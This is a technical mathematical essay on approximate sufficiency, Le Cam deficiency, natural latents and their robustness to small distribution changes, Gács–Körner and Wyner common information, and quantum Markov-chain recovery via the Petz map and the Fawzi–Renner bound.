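A deterministic latent is a function of the observables, so it is a summary of the data. Statisticians have studied such summaries since about 1920, when R. A. Fisher introduced the *sufficient statistic*, a function T of the data that keeps all their information about a parameter θ. For flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips gives no further information about the bias.

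Let X be the readings X1, ..., Xn. T is sufficient if I(θ;X|T) = 0 and approximately sufficient if I(θ;X|T) ≤ ε. Alice asks for this guarantee when her latent is noisy, with θ as her latent and T as Bob's. The stochastic redundancy conditions have the same form, where the statistic is one observable for strong redundancy and any n−1 observables for weak redundancy.

A sufficient statistic T does not always mediate, because the data points can still depend on one another once T is known. For example, noisy readings remain dependent given their exact mean, and die rolls remain dependent given their exact face frequencies. Bob can restore mediation by drawing a value of θ from its distribution given T, which is the same as its distribution given all the data.

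### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose someone must choose an action based on the data, with a penalty between 0 and 1. If they have kept only T, they can use it to simulate the full data, then apply the rule they would have used on the real data. If T loses ε bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that this raises the average penalty by at most √(ε ln 2/2), or about 0.59√ε. For a loss of 0.01 bits, the increase is at most 0.06. But this is an average over the prior for θ, so the increase could be much larger for values of θ that are unlikely under the prior.

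The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure that doesn't depend on a prior. The *deficiency* of T is the error of the best imitation at the worst value of θ:

δ = inf over K of sup over θ of ½ Σ|Pθ(x) − Qθ(x)|.

Here K is a procedure that generates imitation data from T without knowing θ, Pθ is the distribution of the real data, and Qθ is the distribution of the imitation data. The factor of ½ makes the largest possible deficiency 1. According to *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016), Le Cam proved that δ is below ε exactly when every decision rule for the full data has a counterpart for T whose expected loss is less than ε higher at every θ.

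Either the loss in bits or the deficiency can be small while the other is large. Let θ record whether a machine has failed today, and suppose the probability of failure is 1/1,000. The data determine θ, and T is a constant. T loses only 0.0114 bits, but its deficiency is 0.5, because one fixed imitation has to match both a record of a failure and a record of no failure. For the opposite case, let θ and the data both be the 1,000-bit message from earlier, and let T be the copy that is blank one time in a thousand. T loses 1 bit on average, but its deficiency is at most 0.001. As the message gets longer, the loss in bits grows while the deficiency stays below 0.001.

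Errors also add up when people summarise summaries. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) notes that tolerances add when one imitation feeds into another, so ten steps with a deficiency of 0.01 each could have a combined deficiency of 0.1. The increase depends on the number of steps rather than the number of variables.

Imitating each reading separately does make the error depend on n. Suppose the readings are normal with a variance of 1, and each imitation's mean is 0.01 too high. For 1,000 readings, the halved total variation distance between the real data and the imitation is 0.13. For a million, it is almost 1, because taking an average is enough to tell them apart. Mariucci's general bound for independent readings grows like √n. A good summary therefore has to keep the error small for the data as a whole, not just for each reading.

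### Which models have a short exact summary

With a normal distribution of unknown mean and variance, any number of readings can be reduced to two numbers, the sample mean and the sample variance. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which dates from 1935 and 1936, concerns when this is possible. Suppose the readings are independent draws from one distribution. Under regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays fixed for every n exists only if the distribution has the form

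P(x|θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ).

Distributions of this form make up an *exponential family*. The vectors f(θ) and g(x) have a fixed length, Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the sufficient statistic is Σg(xi). Normal distributions and coin flips are examples.

*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) explains that for other models, the dimension of any sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. One such model is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails and density 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)). An exact summary of 1,000 Cauchy readings has to determine the whole sorted list.

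The theorem requires that the range of possible readings not depend on θ. This excludes cases such as readings uniform between 0 and θ, where the largest reading is a sufficient statistic even though the distributions are not an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys's textbook left out this condition, which made its version of the theorem false. The theorem also requires some smoothness. Without it, a single real number could encode a whole list of readings in its digits, so a statistic's dimension would not limit how much information it holds.

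We also learn little from the theorem about a latent with only a few possible values. If there are m values, their probabilities given the data are a sufficient statistic, and m−1 numbers are enough to specify them, for every n and any distribution. If Alice only wants to know whether θ is 0 or 1, one number computed from a million Cauchy readings is as useful to her as the readings themselves. *KPD is a weak obstruction* quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes on the general point that different priors can make different aspects of the data irrelevant.

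That post also objects to the theorem's assumption of independence. If we assume only that the order of the readings doesn't matter, sums of their powers (Σxi, Σxi², and so on) can replace them, but fully replacing n readings takes about n such sums. To get a shorter summary, the post assumes that only the first few matter.

### What a small error allows

Le Cam showed that smooth models in general have an *asymptotically sufficient* statistic of fixed dimension, meaning that its error tends to zero as n grows. Hayashi and Tan give the example of the maximum likelihood estimator, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. It therefore has one number per parameter, whether or not the model is an exponential family.

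This works because, in a large sample of n readings, only values of θ within a few multiples of 1/√n of the truth remain plausible. Over that range, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data as a function of θ) of a smooth model is almost a parabola. Its curvature is nearly the same in every large sample, so the position of its peak determines almost everything else about it. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) makes a related contrast between exact sufficiency, "a demanding, global requirement", and the slope of the log-likelihood, a local quantity that requires only smoothness.

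For Cauchy readings with a broad prior, the curvature at the peak varies between samples by a fraction of about √(2.5/n). This variation is nearly all that the estimator leaves out, and it corresponds to a loss of about 0.9/n bits. Summarizing 1,000 readings with a single number loses about 0.0009 bits, while an exact summary has to preserve all 1,000 values.

Within exponential families, approximation saves much less space. An exact count of heads in 1,000 flips has 1,001 possible values, so it takes about 10 bits to store. Hayashi and Tan's approximate summaries need about half as many bits. They also work across the whole range of θ, whereas the classical result for the maximum likelihood estimator is local.

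Allowing a small error therefore removes most of the exact theorem's restrictions on which models have short summaries. A model with a short, approximately sufficient summary need not be close to an exponential family.

### The theorem in early work on natural abstractions

Before working on natural latents, Wentworth tried to use the exact theorem to work out what form abstractions take. His post *Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* covers variables that are independent given θ but may have different distributions. If a D-dimensional summary is exactly sufficient, all but at most D of the variables must follow the exponential form. A further version lets each variable interact directly with a few neighbours. If each has at most k neighbours, counting the other direct causes of anything it affects, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so there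 are fewer than 36D exceptions however large the circuit is.

Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should mostly fit the exponential form. This would be useful because a short list of features could represent a probability distribution over a huge number of variables.

Real summaries are only approximate, however. The post argues that its methods are "smooth", so small violations of the assumptions should cause only small errors in the conclusion, but it gives no error bound. The Cauchy example shows that any such bound must get worse as n grows if we measure the violation in lost bits. The loss from the one-number summary falls towards zero, but each reading's distribution stays the same, so that distribution remains just as far from any exponential family with a one-number summary.

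Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, turned Wentworth's proof sketch into a nearly complete formal theorem. They also criticised his wider programme for proving results about infinite limits when useful abstractions belong to finite systems. Their example is the rotation speed of a gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy. They aim this criticism mainly at the Telephone theorem, which describes the information that survives over infinite distances. But the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem has a similar gap, because it assumes exact sufficiency. Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were needed, and said they had been harder than he expected.

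Another problem is that the theorem assumes a short summary exists, while a theory of abstraction should explain why one does. In *Maxent and Abstractions Current Best Arguments*, Wentworth proposed that, given the right high-level variables, the low-level ones follow a maximum-entropy distribution whose features are sums of local terms. He offered two partial arguments and said he had no fully satisfying general one. He later believed he had a proof, but it contained an error. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that he then thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be wrong.

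The theorems about natural latents avoid this dependence on an exact form, because they don't require the observables to have any particular distribution.

### Keeping only the signs

A summary can discard a fixed share of the information in each reading and still lose only a fraction of a bit in total. For example, suppose there are n readings of θ with normal noise of variance 1, and θ is close to zero. The summary T records only the sign of each reading.

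*Fisher information* measures how sharply the distribution of a reading changes with θ. For large samples, the precision of the best estimate is the total Fisher information. Each full reading contributes 1, and each sign contributes 2/π, or about 0.637, when θ is near zero. An estimate from the signs of 1,000 readings is therefore about as precise as one from 637 full readings.

Each doubling of precision is worth half a bit, so the total loss is

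½ log₂ n − ½ log₂ (2n/π) = ½ log₂ (π/2) ≈ 0.33 bits.

The n cancels. The table shows how the loss approaches this value when θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. All amounts are in bits.

| Readings | Information about θ in the full readings | Loss from keeping only the signs | n times the loss for one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0072 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
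| 10,000 | 3.33 | 0.32 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.64 | 0.33 | 2,600 |

Adding up the separate losses greatly overestimates the total loss, and the sum soon exceeds all the information the readings contain. This happens because the readings all carry information about the same θ, so the other readings supply most of what any one sign leaves out. If someone starts with all the signs and then learns the full readings one at a time, each reading adds between 0.26/n and 0.41/n bits, so the n readings together add between 0.26 and 0.41 bits, however large n is.

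The signs also nearly mediate between the readings. Given all n signs, the remaining total correlation is about 0.09 bits for any n. If Bob uses the list of signs as his latent, both his total mediation error and the information he is missing about Alice's θ stay bounded as n grows.

The loss doesn't vanish, though. An estimate from the signs has a margin of error about 25% larger than one from the full readings, and matching the full readings would take 57% more signs. The deficiency doesn't tend to zero either. For large n, the deficiency is at most about 0.11 if θ is within 0.1 of zero. If θ can be any number, the deficiency is 1, because all the signs are almost certain to be positive whether θ is 10 or 1,000. The 0.33 bits therefore depends on a prior that keeps θ near zero.

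### When the number of parameters grows

The losses do add up if each reading has its own parameter. Suppose Xi measures θi with normal noise of variance 1, and the θi have independent standard normal priors. A full reading gives 0.5 bits about its parameter, and its sign alone gives 0.279 bits. The other readings don't depend on θi, so they can't supply the missing 0.221 bits. Keeping only the signs of 1,000 readings therefore loses 221 bits. The relative error is 44% for any number of readings, whereas for a million readings of one shared parameter it is about 5%.

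Between these extremes, suppose n readings fall into d equal, large groups, each with its own parameter near zero. Keeping only the signs loses about 0.33 bits per group, or 0.33d bits in total. Like the d/2 bits lost by keeping half the sample, this loss depends on the number of parameters, so it stays constant as n grows only if d stays fixed.

Even losses that vanish for one parameter as the sample grows can add up to a large total across many parameters. If n Cauchy readings are split evenly into d groups, the maximum likelihood estimate for each group loses about 0.9d/n bits, so the total loss is about 0.9d²/n bits. With a million readings, the total is about 0.009 bits for 100 groups but 90 bits for 10,000 groups. The total tends to zero only if d grows more slowly than √n.

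A similar limit applies to prediction. Hayashi and Tan assume that a good estimator of d parameters has an average relative entropy of about d/(2n) nats per reading from the true distribution. Over n new readings, this adds up to d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per parameter. With a fixed number of parameters, the error per reading tends to zero. If there is one parameter for every 100 readings, the error stays at about 0.007 bits per reading, and the total grows in proportion to n.

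A gas at equilibrium has one temperature, however many chunks of it an observer measures. If the temperature varies from place to place, a larger volume may have more local temperatures to estimate, so the number of parameters can grow with the number of measurements.

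## Small changes in the distribution that remove or alter a shared variable

All the guarantees so far assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call Agreement on Observables. Two agents who learned from different samples will rarely meet it. Near-agreement is enough for a latent with few possible values but not for one with many, because changing the distribution by one part in a thousand can create or destroy a latent with thousands of bits.

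### Two kinds of common information

Two quantities from the 1970s measure what a pair of variables shares, and neither is the same as mutual information.

*Gács–Körner common information* is the entropy of the largest variable that one can compute with certainty from X1 alone and from X2 alone. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) describes this shared variable using a graph. Each value of X1 and each value of X2 is a point, and a line joins two values if they can occur together. The shared variable is the label of the connected piece that contains the observed values, which is the block label in the earlier block table.

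*Wyner common information* is the least information that a latent Λ can carry about X1 and X2 while making them conditionally independent, i.e. the smallest I(Λ;X1,X2) for which I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

Mutual information is always at least the Gács–Körner common information and at most the Wyner common information. Wang and colleagues list several equivalent conditions for equality. If either common information equals the mutual information, so does the other, and this happens exactly when X1 and X2 have an exact natural latent.

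A little noise breaks the equality between mutual information and Gács–Körner information. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), X1 is a fair bit and X2 copies it, except that 1% of the time X2 is a fresh coin flip. Without noise, both quantities are 1 bit. With it, the mutual information is 0.955 bits and the Gács–Körner information is zero. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes the same drop to zero for any positive amount of noise. The drop occurs because the noise makes every entry in the joint probability table positive, so the table no longer splits into blocks.

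Wang and colleagues prove that Wyner's common information changes smoothly with the distribution as long as the variables have a fixed, finite set of values. But noise makes it larger than the mutual information. If X2 is a copy of X1 that is wrong 10% of the time, their mutual information is 0.531 bits, while the simplest exact mediator carries 0.873 bits.

This gap is a lower limit on redundancy error. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives an identity that holds for any latent and any distribution:

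I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

If Λ mediates exactly, the last term is zero, and the two redundancy errors add up to at least the Wyner information minus the mutual information. For the bit that is wrong 10% of the time, this lower bound is 0.342 bits.

The gap can even grow as the noise shrinks. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, it is log₂(1 + ρ) bits, which approaches 1 bit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 the variables are identical and the gap drops to zero. So for two nearly perfect thermometers, the smallest total redundancy error an exact mediator can have is almost 1 bit, or about half a bit per side, as when we split a sample in two. Allowing some mediation error can reduce this error, but for nearly identical normal variables the largest of the three errors can't go below about 0.21 bits.

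### Why the size of the system matters

Suppose two distributions over a variable with A possible values are so close that no event's probability differs by more than δ. It is then possible to draw one value from each distribution in such a way that the two values match with probability 1 − δ. Someone who knows one value has at most h(δ) bits of uncertainty about whether the other matches it, and at most log₂ A bits about the other value when it doesn't. The two entropies therefore differ by at most

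h(δ) + δ log₂ A.

Mark Fannes proved a bound of this type for quantum systems, and Robert Alicki, Fannes and Andreas Winter extended it to conditional entropy. The bound grows with log₂ A, which equals n log₂ q for n variables with q values each, so a fixed δ allows total entropy to change by an amount proportional to n. The change per variable stays below about δ log₂ q plus a term that vanishes as n grows.

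The total really can change this much. Let X1 and X2 be independent blocks of 1,000,000 random bits. Then change the distribution so that, with probability 0.001, X2 is a copy of X1. No event's probability changes by more than 0.001. A constant latent had no mediation error before the change, and now it has

0.001 × 1,000,000 − h(0.001) = 999.99 bits.

The table extends the example to other copying probabilities. Whenever X2 isn't a copy, it is independent of X1. Values are rounded to the nearest bit.

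| How often X2 copies X1 | Gács–Körner information | Mutual information | Wyner information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% of the time | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Always | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Wyner information is continuous here, but a change of 0.001 in probability shifts it by 1,000 bits. With blocks of a billion bits, the same change would shift it by a million bits.

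Although the constant latent fails, a good latent still exists. Let M equal the common value of the two blocks when they match, and be blank when they don't. M mediates almost perfectly. One block determines M except for whether M is blank, so each redundancy error is only h(0.001) = 0.0114 bits. The small change has replaced a natural latent of zero bits with one of about 1,000 bits. But M is blank 99.9% of the time, so an agent who ignores it is wrong only one time in a thousand, which is harmless unless something selects for those rare cases.

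Noise that affects each bit separately is much worse for natural latents than a rare failure of the whole copy. Suppose X2 copies all million bits of X1, but each bit has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) studies which triples of mediation error and two stochastic redundancy errors latents can achieve. It shows that the errors of any latent for n independent copies of a pair are at least n times some triple achievable for a single pair. For one bit with a 0.1% error rate, the redundancy errors of an exact mediator total at least 0.0104 bits, so for a million bits they total at least 10,400 bits. By comparison, M had a total redundancy error of 0.023 bits when the whole copy failed 0.1% of the time.

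The noise matters less if each block stores many copies of the shared information. If X1 is a fair bit repeated 101 times, and X2 is a copy of X1 with 10% of its bits wrong, a majority vote over X2 has less than one chance in a billion billion of giving the wrong bit, so the bit is still an excellent natural latent even though the noise is 100 times stronger.

### The tiny-mixtures example

In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth asked whether two distributions must have similar natural latents when the relative entropy between them is small. He had hoped to bound the difference between the latents in proportion to the relative entropy, but found a counterexample.

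X1 and X2 are again blocks of a million bits. There are two hypotheses about the channel between them: either X2 is an exact copy of X1, or the blocks are independent. Alice gives independence a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob gives copying that same probability. The relative entropy between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move one agent to the other's view.

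Alice uses a copy of X1 as her latent. It mediates exactly, but has a redundancy error of about 2⁻³⁰ bits (a billionth of a bit) because there is a small chance that X2 is unrelated. Bob uses a constant, which has no redundancy error and a mediation error of about 2⁻³⁰ bits. Both latents are almost perfectly natural for the agents who use them, yet they differ by a million bits. With longer blocks and smaller mixing probabilities, both errors can tend to zero while the difference grows exponentially in the relative entropy.

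One could object that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree, because she expects the blocks to match, he expects them not to, and a single observation would almost certainly show which of them is right. Wentworth grants that the two distributions are intuitively very different, but wants to keep relative entropy because he hopes to connect the theory to thermodynamics. A commenter questions whether the result is undesirable, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole field.

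The problem remains even when the relative entropy is much smaller. Suppose Alice thinks X2 copies X1 one time in a billion, and Bob thinks it does so one time in a thousand. The relative entropy between their distributions is below 0.02 bits in both directions. Alice's constant latent has a mediation error of 0.001 bits, and Bob's M has redundancy errors of 0.0114 bits. Under Bob's distribution, Alice's constant leaves about 1,000 bits of M unknown.

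A related effect occurs in neural networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of models, a small relative entropy between two models' predictions doesn't guarantee similar internal representations. It also reports image classifiers, trained on the same data, that perform about equally well but represent the images differently. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) constructs two models with a relative entropy of about 0.002 that assign identical vectors to their inputs, but whose vectors for the possible outputs are far from linearly related. Lengthening the vectors makes the relative entropy arbitrarily small. However, the 2025 paper also proves that representations are similar, up to a linear transformation, when the models' predictions are close by a different measure of distance.

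### When near-agreement is enough

All the examples with large gaps involve large latents. For a latent with few possible values, a short extension of the two-variable theorem covers near-agreement regardless of the system's size.

Suppose Alice's latent Λ' has k possible values, and no event's probability differs by more than δ between her distribution and Bob's. As before, match outcomes from the two distributions so that they coincide with probability 1 − δ. When they coincide, Alice's rule can give the same latent in both. When they don't, the latent has at most log₂ k bits of uncertainty. So H(Λ'|X1) is at most h(δ) + δ log₂ k higher under Bob's distribution than under Alice's, and the same goes for H(Λ'|X2). Bob's latent Λ already mediates under his own distribution, so the theorem applies there:

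H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red + 2[h(δ) + δ log₂ k].

For a given δ, the amount the disagreement can add depends on the size of Alice's latent, not on the size of the observables. If δ is 0.001, the disagreement adds at most 0.025 bits when her latent is a single bit, and up to 2,000 bits when it is a million-bit block.

Alice and Bob also only need to nearly agree about the two observables in the theorem, as long as Alice computes her latent from those two. This helps in large systems, where slight disagreements about each of a million variables can make their full distributions almost completely different, even though their distributions over any two variables may still be very close.

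Wentworth and Lorell's appendix has a result for latents of any size, but it requires a distribution Q with an exact natural latent. If another distribution P satisfies D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, and an agent with distribution P draws the latent by the same rule as under Q, then none of its stochastic errors exceeds ε. This bound doesn't contain n either.

When the independent blocks begin to match 0.1% of the time, the relative entropy D(P‖Q) is 1,000 bits if P is the changed distribution and Q is the original, but 0.0014 bits if they are swapped. Only the larger figure gives an upper bound on the constant latent's error after the change.

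Exactness also matters. In the tiny-mixtures example, Alice's copy of X1 has an error of a billionth of a bit under her distribution. Under Bob's distribution, which is only 50 bits away, the copy has a redundancy error of almost a million bits.

### Choosing a latent that survives the change

Wentworth accepts that the theorems are not always robust when agents only approximately agree on the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers three possible solutions. One is to measure closeness differently. Another is to assume a single true distribution and have both agents look for latents they believe are natural under it. The third is to require a latent that stays natural when the probabilities change.

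The tiny-mixtures example has such a latent, M, which records the common value of the blocks or is blank if they differ. M works for both agents, with errors below a ten-trillionth of a bit under either distribution, so it is better than the latents Alice and Bob chose. Even if the two hypotheses are equally likely, its redundancy errors are only 1 bit each. A commenter on the post similarly suggests that realistic agents would work out a separate latent for each hypothesis and keep track of which hypothesis is true, as people do with competing theories. Including the name of the hypothesis in a latent adds at most the initial uncertainty about which hypothesis holds to its redundancy error.

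Wentworth's candidate is the latent from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, obtained by redrawing each observable given the others. In the example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the observables. But the agents nearly agree on what a given value of the latent implies, with their distributions for the observables given that value differing by only about 100 bits on average.

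A bound on this difference holds for any two distributions P and Q. Redrawing n observables means using n conditional distributions, and the relative entropy between the two agents' versions of each one is at most D(P‖Q). The observables themselves contribute another D(P‖Q), so the average difference is at most

(n + 1) D(P‖Q).

Wentworth's bound gives 150 bits for two observables and 50 bits of relative entropy. He calls the bound mediocre because of the factor of n. He suggests working with few variables at a time and thinks a better proof could improve the bound a lot.

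A follow-up post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property. Its setup is a mixture of distributions P1, ..., Pk with weights α1, ..., αk, and one fixed rule for drawing the latent from the observables. If the latent is natural to within ε for every choice of weights, it is also natural to within ε for each Pj, because one choice puts all the weight on Pj.

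The post also considers a weaker requirement, that the errors be at most ε at the actual weights and not change, to first order, when the weights shift slightly. For redundancy, the conclusion holds even without the condition on small shifts, because the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. The error under Pj is therefore at most ε/αj. This bound is weak for improbable hypotheses. In the tiny-mixtures example, dividing Alice's error by 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a million bits, which is her latent's error when the blocks are independent.

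The post claims a similar bound for mediation, but there is a counterexample with two fair coins that always match under P1 and never match under P2. If each hypothesis has weight ½, the coins are independent in the mixture, so a constant latent has no error. With weight α on P1, the constant latent's mediation error is 1 − h(α), which has zero slope at α = ½, so the condition on small shifts also holds. Yet under P1 alone, the mediation error is 1 bit. With more hypotheses about longer strings, the error can be arbitrarily large.

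The same assumptions do imply a weaker bound, that the mediation error under Pj is at most ε + log₂(1/αj). The coins attain this bound. To rule out cases like the coins, we have to require that the latent stay natural over a wide range of weights, as M does.

### The algorithmic version

Another way to avoid the problem is to consider only the data that the agents actually observed, instead of averaging over possible outcomes. *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* does this with Solomonoff inductors, idealised predictors that consider every computer program and favour shorter ones. In its example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink, and the bartender serves another of the same kind. The post is about how two such predictors could agree on the category after so little communication.

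The observables become strings of data, x1, ..., xn, and K(a|b) is the length of the shortest program that prints a when given b. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation:** Λ and one private string for each xi together form almost the shortest description of all the data.
- **Redundancy:** Λ' and a private string for xi form almost the shortest description of xi alone, for every i.

If these descriptions are within ε and ε' bits of the shortest possible, then

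K(Λ'|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε' + log K(x1,x2)),

so a short program can compute Λ' from Λ. As in the probabilistic theorem, any two of the strings are enough. The last term grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. For two unrelated million-bit strings, the logarithm is about 21 bits, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

Tiny mixtures are not a problem here, because the actual strings either match or don't. Both agents will find a latent that contains the string if x2 is a copy of a random string x1, and almost nothing if the strings are unrelated. The agents may use different programming languages or start from different priors, provided they add the number of bits needed to translate between them to the errors. In the tiny-mixtures example, translation would take around 50 bits instead of a million, and this number would not grow with the blocks.

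This solves only part of the problem. The agents can have different priors, but they must observe the same strings, a requirement the post calls "our most egregious simplification". Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so the agents can't check in general whether their descriptions are nearly the shortest. A reviewer points out that the post gives no rigorous examples of these latents and no proof that they exist.

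Noise can prevent two strings from having a shared latent, as it does in the probabilistic case. Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, recounts that Andrei Muchnik and Andrei Romashchenko found many pairs of strings whose mutual information can't be captured by any third string that is easily computed from both. He also proves a quantitative version of the Gács–Körner theorem. Two long strings can therefore share a lot of information without having a latent for the agents to agree on.

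## Recovering one missing part, classical and quantum

A little noise can leave two variables sharing a lot of information but no exact latent. A weaker requirement is that a lost part of a system can be rebuilt from another part. For ordinary random variables, a good rebuild is possible whenever the distribution is close, measured in bits, to an exact Markov chain, and the closest chain is the rebuilt distribution itself. For quantum systems the two properties are not equivalent, and only the ability to rebuild has a guarantee that does not depend on the system's size.

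### Redrawing the lost part

Let A, B and C have the joint distribution P, and suppose someone loses C but still has B. The obvious repair is to draw a new value from P(C|B), which gives the distribution

Q(a,b,c) = P(a,b) P(c|b).

This restores the relation between B and C exactly. It restores the relation between A and C only as far as that relation runs through B. The error in bits is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a,b,c) log₂ [P(c|a,b)/P(c|b)] = H(C|B) − H(C|A,B) = I(A;C|B).

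Q is a Markov chain A-B-C, and no other chain is closer to P. For any chain M, splitting the logarithm into three parts gives

D(P‖M) = I(A;C|B) + D(P_AB‖M_AB) + Σ P(b) D(P_C|b‖M_C|b).

The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero when M = Q.

*Approximate quantum Markov chains* (Sutter, 2018) uses these facts to compare three definitions of a classical Markov chain: A and C are independent given B, B alone is enough to redraw C, or I(A;C|B) is zero. The definitions stay equivalent when they hold only approximately, if the error is measured in bits.

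By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 distance between P and Q is at most √(2 ln 2 · I(A;C|B)), or about 1.18√I. If I(A;C|B) is 0.01 bits, the distance is at most 0.118, so no event's probability changes by more than 0.059, however many bits C has.

In the bag of trick coins, let A be the identity of the coin, B the first toss and C the second. Redrawing the second toss from the first gives an error of 0.211 bits, which equals the coin's stochastic redundancy error. The new toss still agrees with the first 82% of the time, but it shows the coin's favoured side 75.6% of the time instead of 90%. The total variation distance is 0.288, within the bound of 0.541.

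### Density operators, partial trace and fidelity

The state of a quantum system is a *density operator* ρ, a square matrix whose eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the matrix is diagonal, its diagonal entries are an ordinary probability distribution. Off-diagonal entries affect the results of some measurements, and no single list of probabilities can replace them. Because of these entries, the product of two density operators can depend on the order of multiplication, which causes most of the difficulty below.

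The *partial trace* is the quantum version of summing over a variable. To get ρ_AB from ρ_ABC, one adds up the entries in which C has the same value in the row and the column. For example, two entangled qubits (two-level systems) in an equal superposition of 00 and 11 have a joint matrix with four entries of ½, two of them off the diagonal. Tracing out one qubit leaves a diagonal matrix with entries ½ and ½, which describes a fair coin.

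The entropy of a density operator is the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. The entangled pair has zero entropy, while each qubit alone has an entropy of 1 bit, so the entropy of one qubit given the other is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Rubboli, Regula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropic measures of quantum information* that a negative value rules out the usual interpretation of conditional entropy as remaining uncertainty.

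Since B may not have a definite value to condition on, the quantum definition of conditional mutual information uses only joint entropies:

I(A;C|B) = H(A,B) + H(B,C) − H(A,B,C) − H(B).

For ordinary variables, this agrees with the earlier definition. It is then an average of mutual informations, one for each value of B, so it cannot be negative. It also cannot be negative for quantum states, but the proof is hard. Elliott Lieb and Mary Beth Ruskai found it in 1973, and physicists call the result strong subadditivity.

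We measure how close two states ρ and σ are in two ways. Their *fidelity* F(ρ,σ) is the sum of the singular values of √ρ√σ, which for ordinary distributions is Σ√(p(x)q(x)). It is 1 if the states are identical and 0 if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Many papers define fidelity as the square of this number. The *trace distance* Δ is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of ρ − σ, which for ordinary distributions is half the total variation distance. It equals the largest possible difference between the two states in the probability of a measurement outcome.

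### Exact recovery and the Petz map

In the 1980s Dénes Petz proved that I(A;C|B) = 0 exactly when some physical operation on B alone can rebuild C together with its correlations with A. He also found an operation that does it:

X ↦ √ρ_BC (ρ_B^(−1/2) X ρ_B^(−1/2) ⊗ 1_C) √ρ_BC.

Here X is the state of B, and ⊗ 1_C adds a blank C system. If all the matrices are diagonal, the formula multiplies X by P(b,c)/P(b), which is P(c|b), so the *Petz map* reduces to redrawing C given B. In general the matrices don't commute, so the formula has square roots on both sides instead of a single quotient.

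Hayden, Jozsa, Petz and Winter worked out in 2004 what such states look like. I(A;C|B) is zero exactly when the state space of B splits into blocks, each made of a left part Lj and a right part Rj, such that

ρ_ABC = ⊕ pj ρ_(A Lj) ⊗ ρ_(Rj C).

The symbol ⊕ means that the blocks lie along the diagonal, with probabilities pj. One can read the block label j from B without disturbing the state. Within a block, A is correlated only with the left part of B and C only with the right part, and the two parts are independent.

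This resembles the block table of an exact natural latent, but it also implies something with no classical counterpart, that A and C are never entangled in an exact quantum Markov chain. Discarding B leaves A and C in a mixture of product states, one for each label. Physicists call such a state *separable*, which means not entangled.

### Small conditional mutual information is enough

The Petz map is a perfect repair when I(A;C|B) is zero, but for a long time nobody knew whether a good repair always exists when it is merely small. Fawzi and Renner (2014), in *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains*, proved that it does. For every state ρ_ABC there is an operation R, acting on B alone, such that

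F(ρ_ABC, R(ρ_AB)) ≥ 2^(−I(A;C|B)/2).

This bound uses the unsquared fidelity. With the squared convention, the right side is 2^(−I). The theorem also implies Δ² ≤ ln 2 · I(A;C|B). For an error of 0.01 bits, the fidelity is at least 0.9965 and the trace distance at most 0.083. The classical bound for the same error is 0.059, so allowing quantum states weakens the bound by only a factor of √2.

The bound does not depend on the dimensions of A, B and C, so 0.01 bits guarantees the same quality of repair whether each is one qubit or a million.

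The guarantee can also be interpreted through a test. In *Operational meaning of quantum measures of recovery*, Cooney, Hirche and colleagues (2016) consider a prover with unlimited computing power who tries to convince a verifier that a state is recoverable. They prove that the prover's best chance of success equals the highest squared fidelity that any recovery operation achieves. With an error of 0.01 bits, that chance is at least 99.3%.

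Fawzi and Renner's theorem left open how much the operation R must depend on the state of A. In the classical case R doesn't depend on A, because P(C|B) involves only B and C. Sutter, Fawzi and Renner (2015), in *Universal recovery map for approximate Markov chains*, proved that the same is true for quantum states. For any given ρ_BC, a single operation satisfies the bound for every state ρ_ABC consistent with it. Their theorem also covers infinite-dimensional systems.

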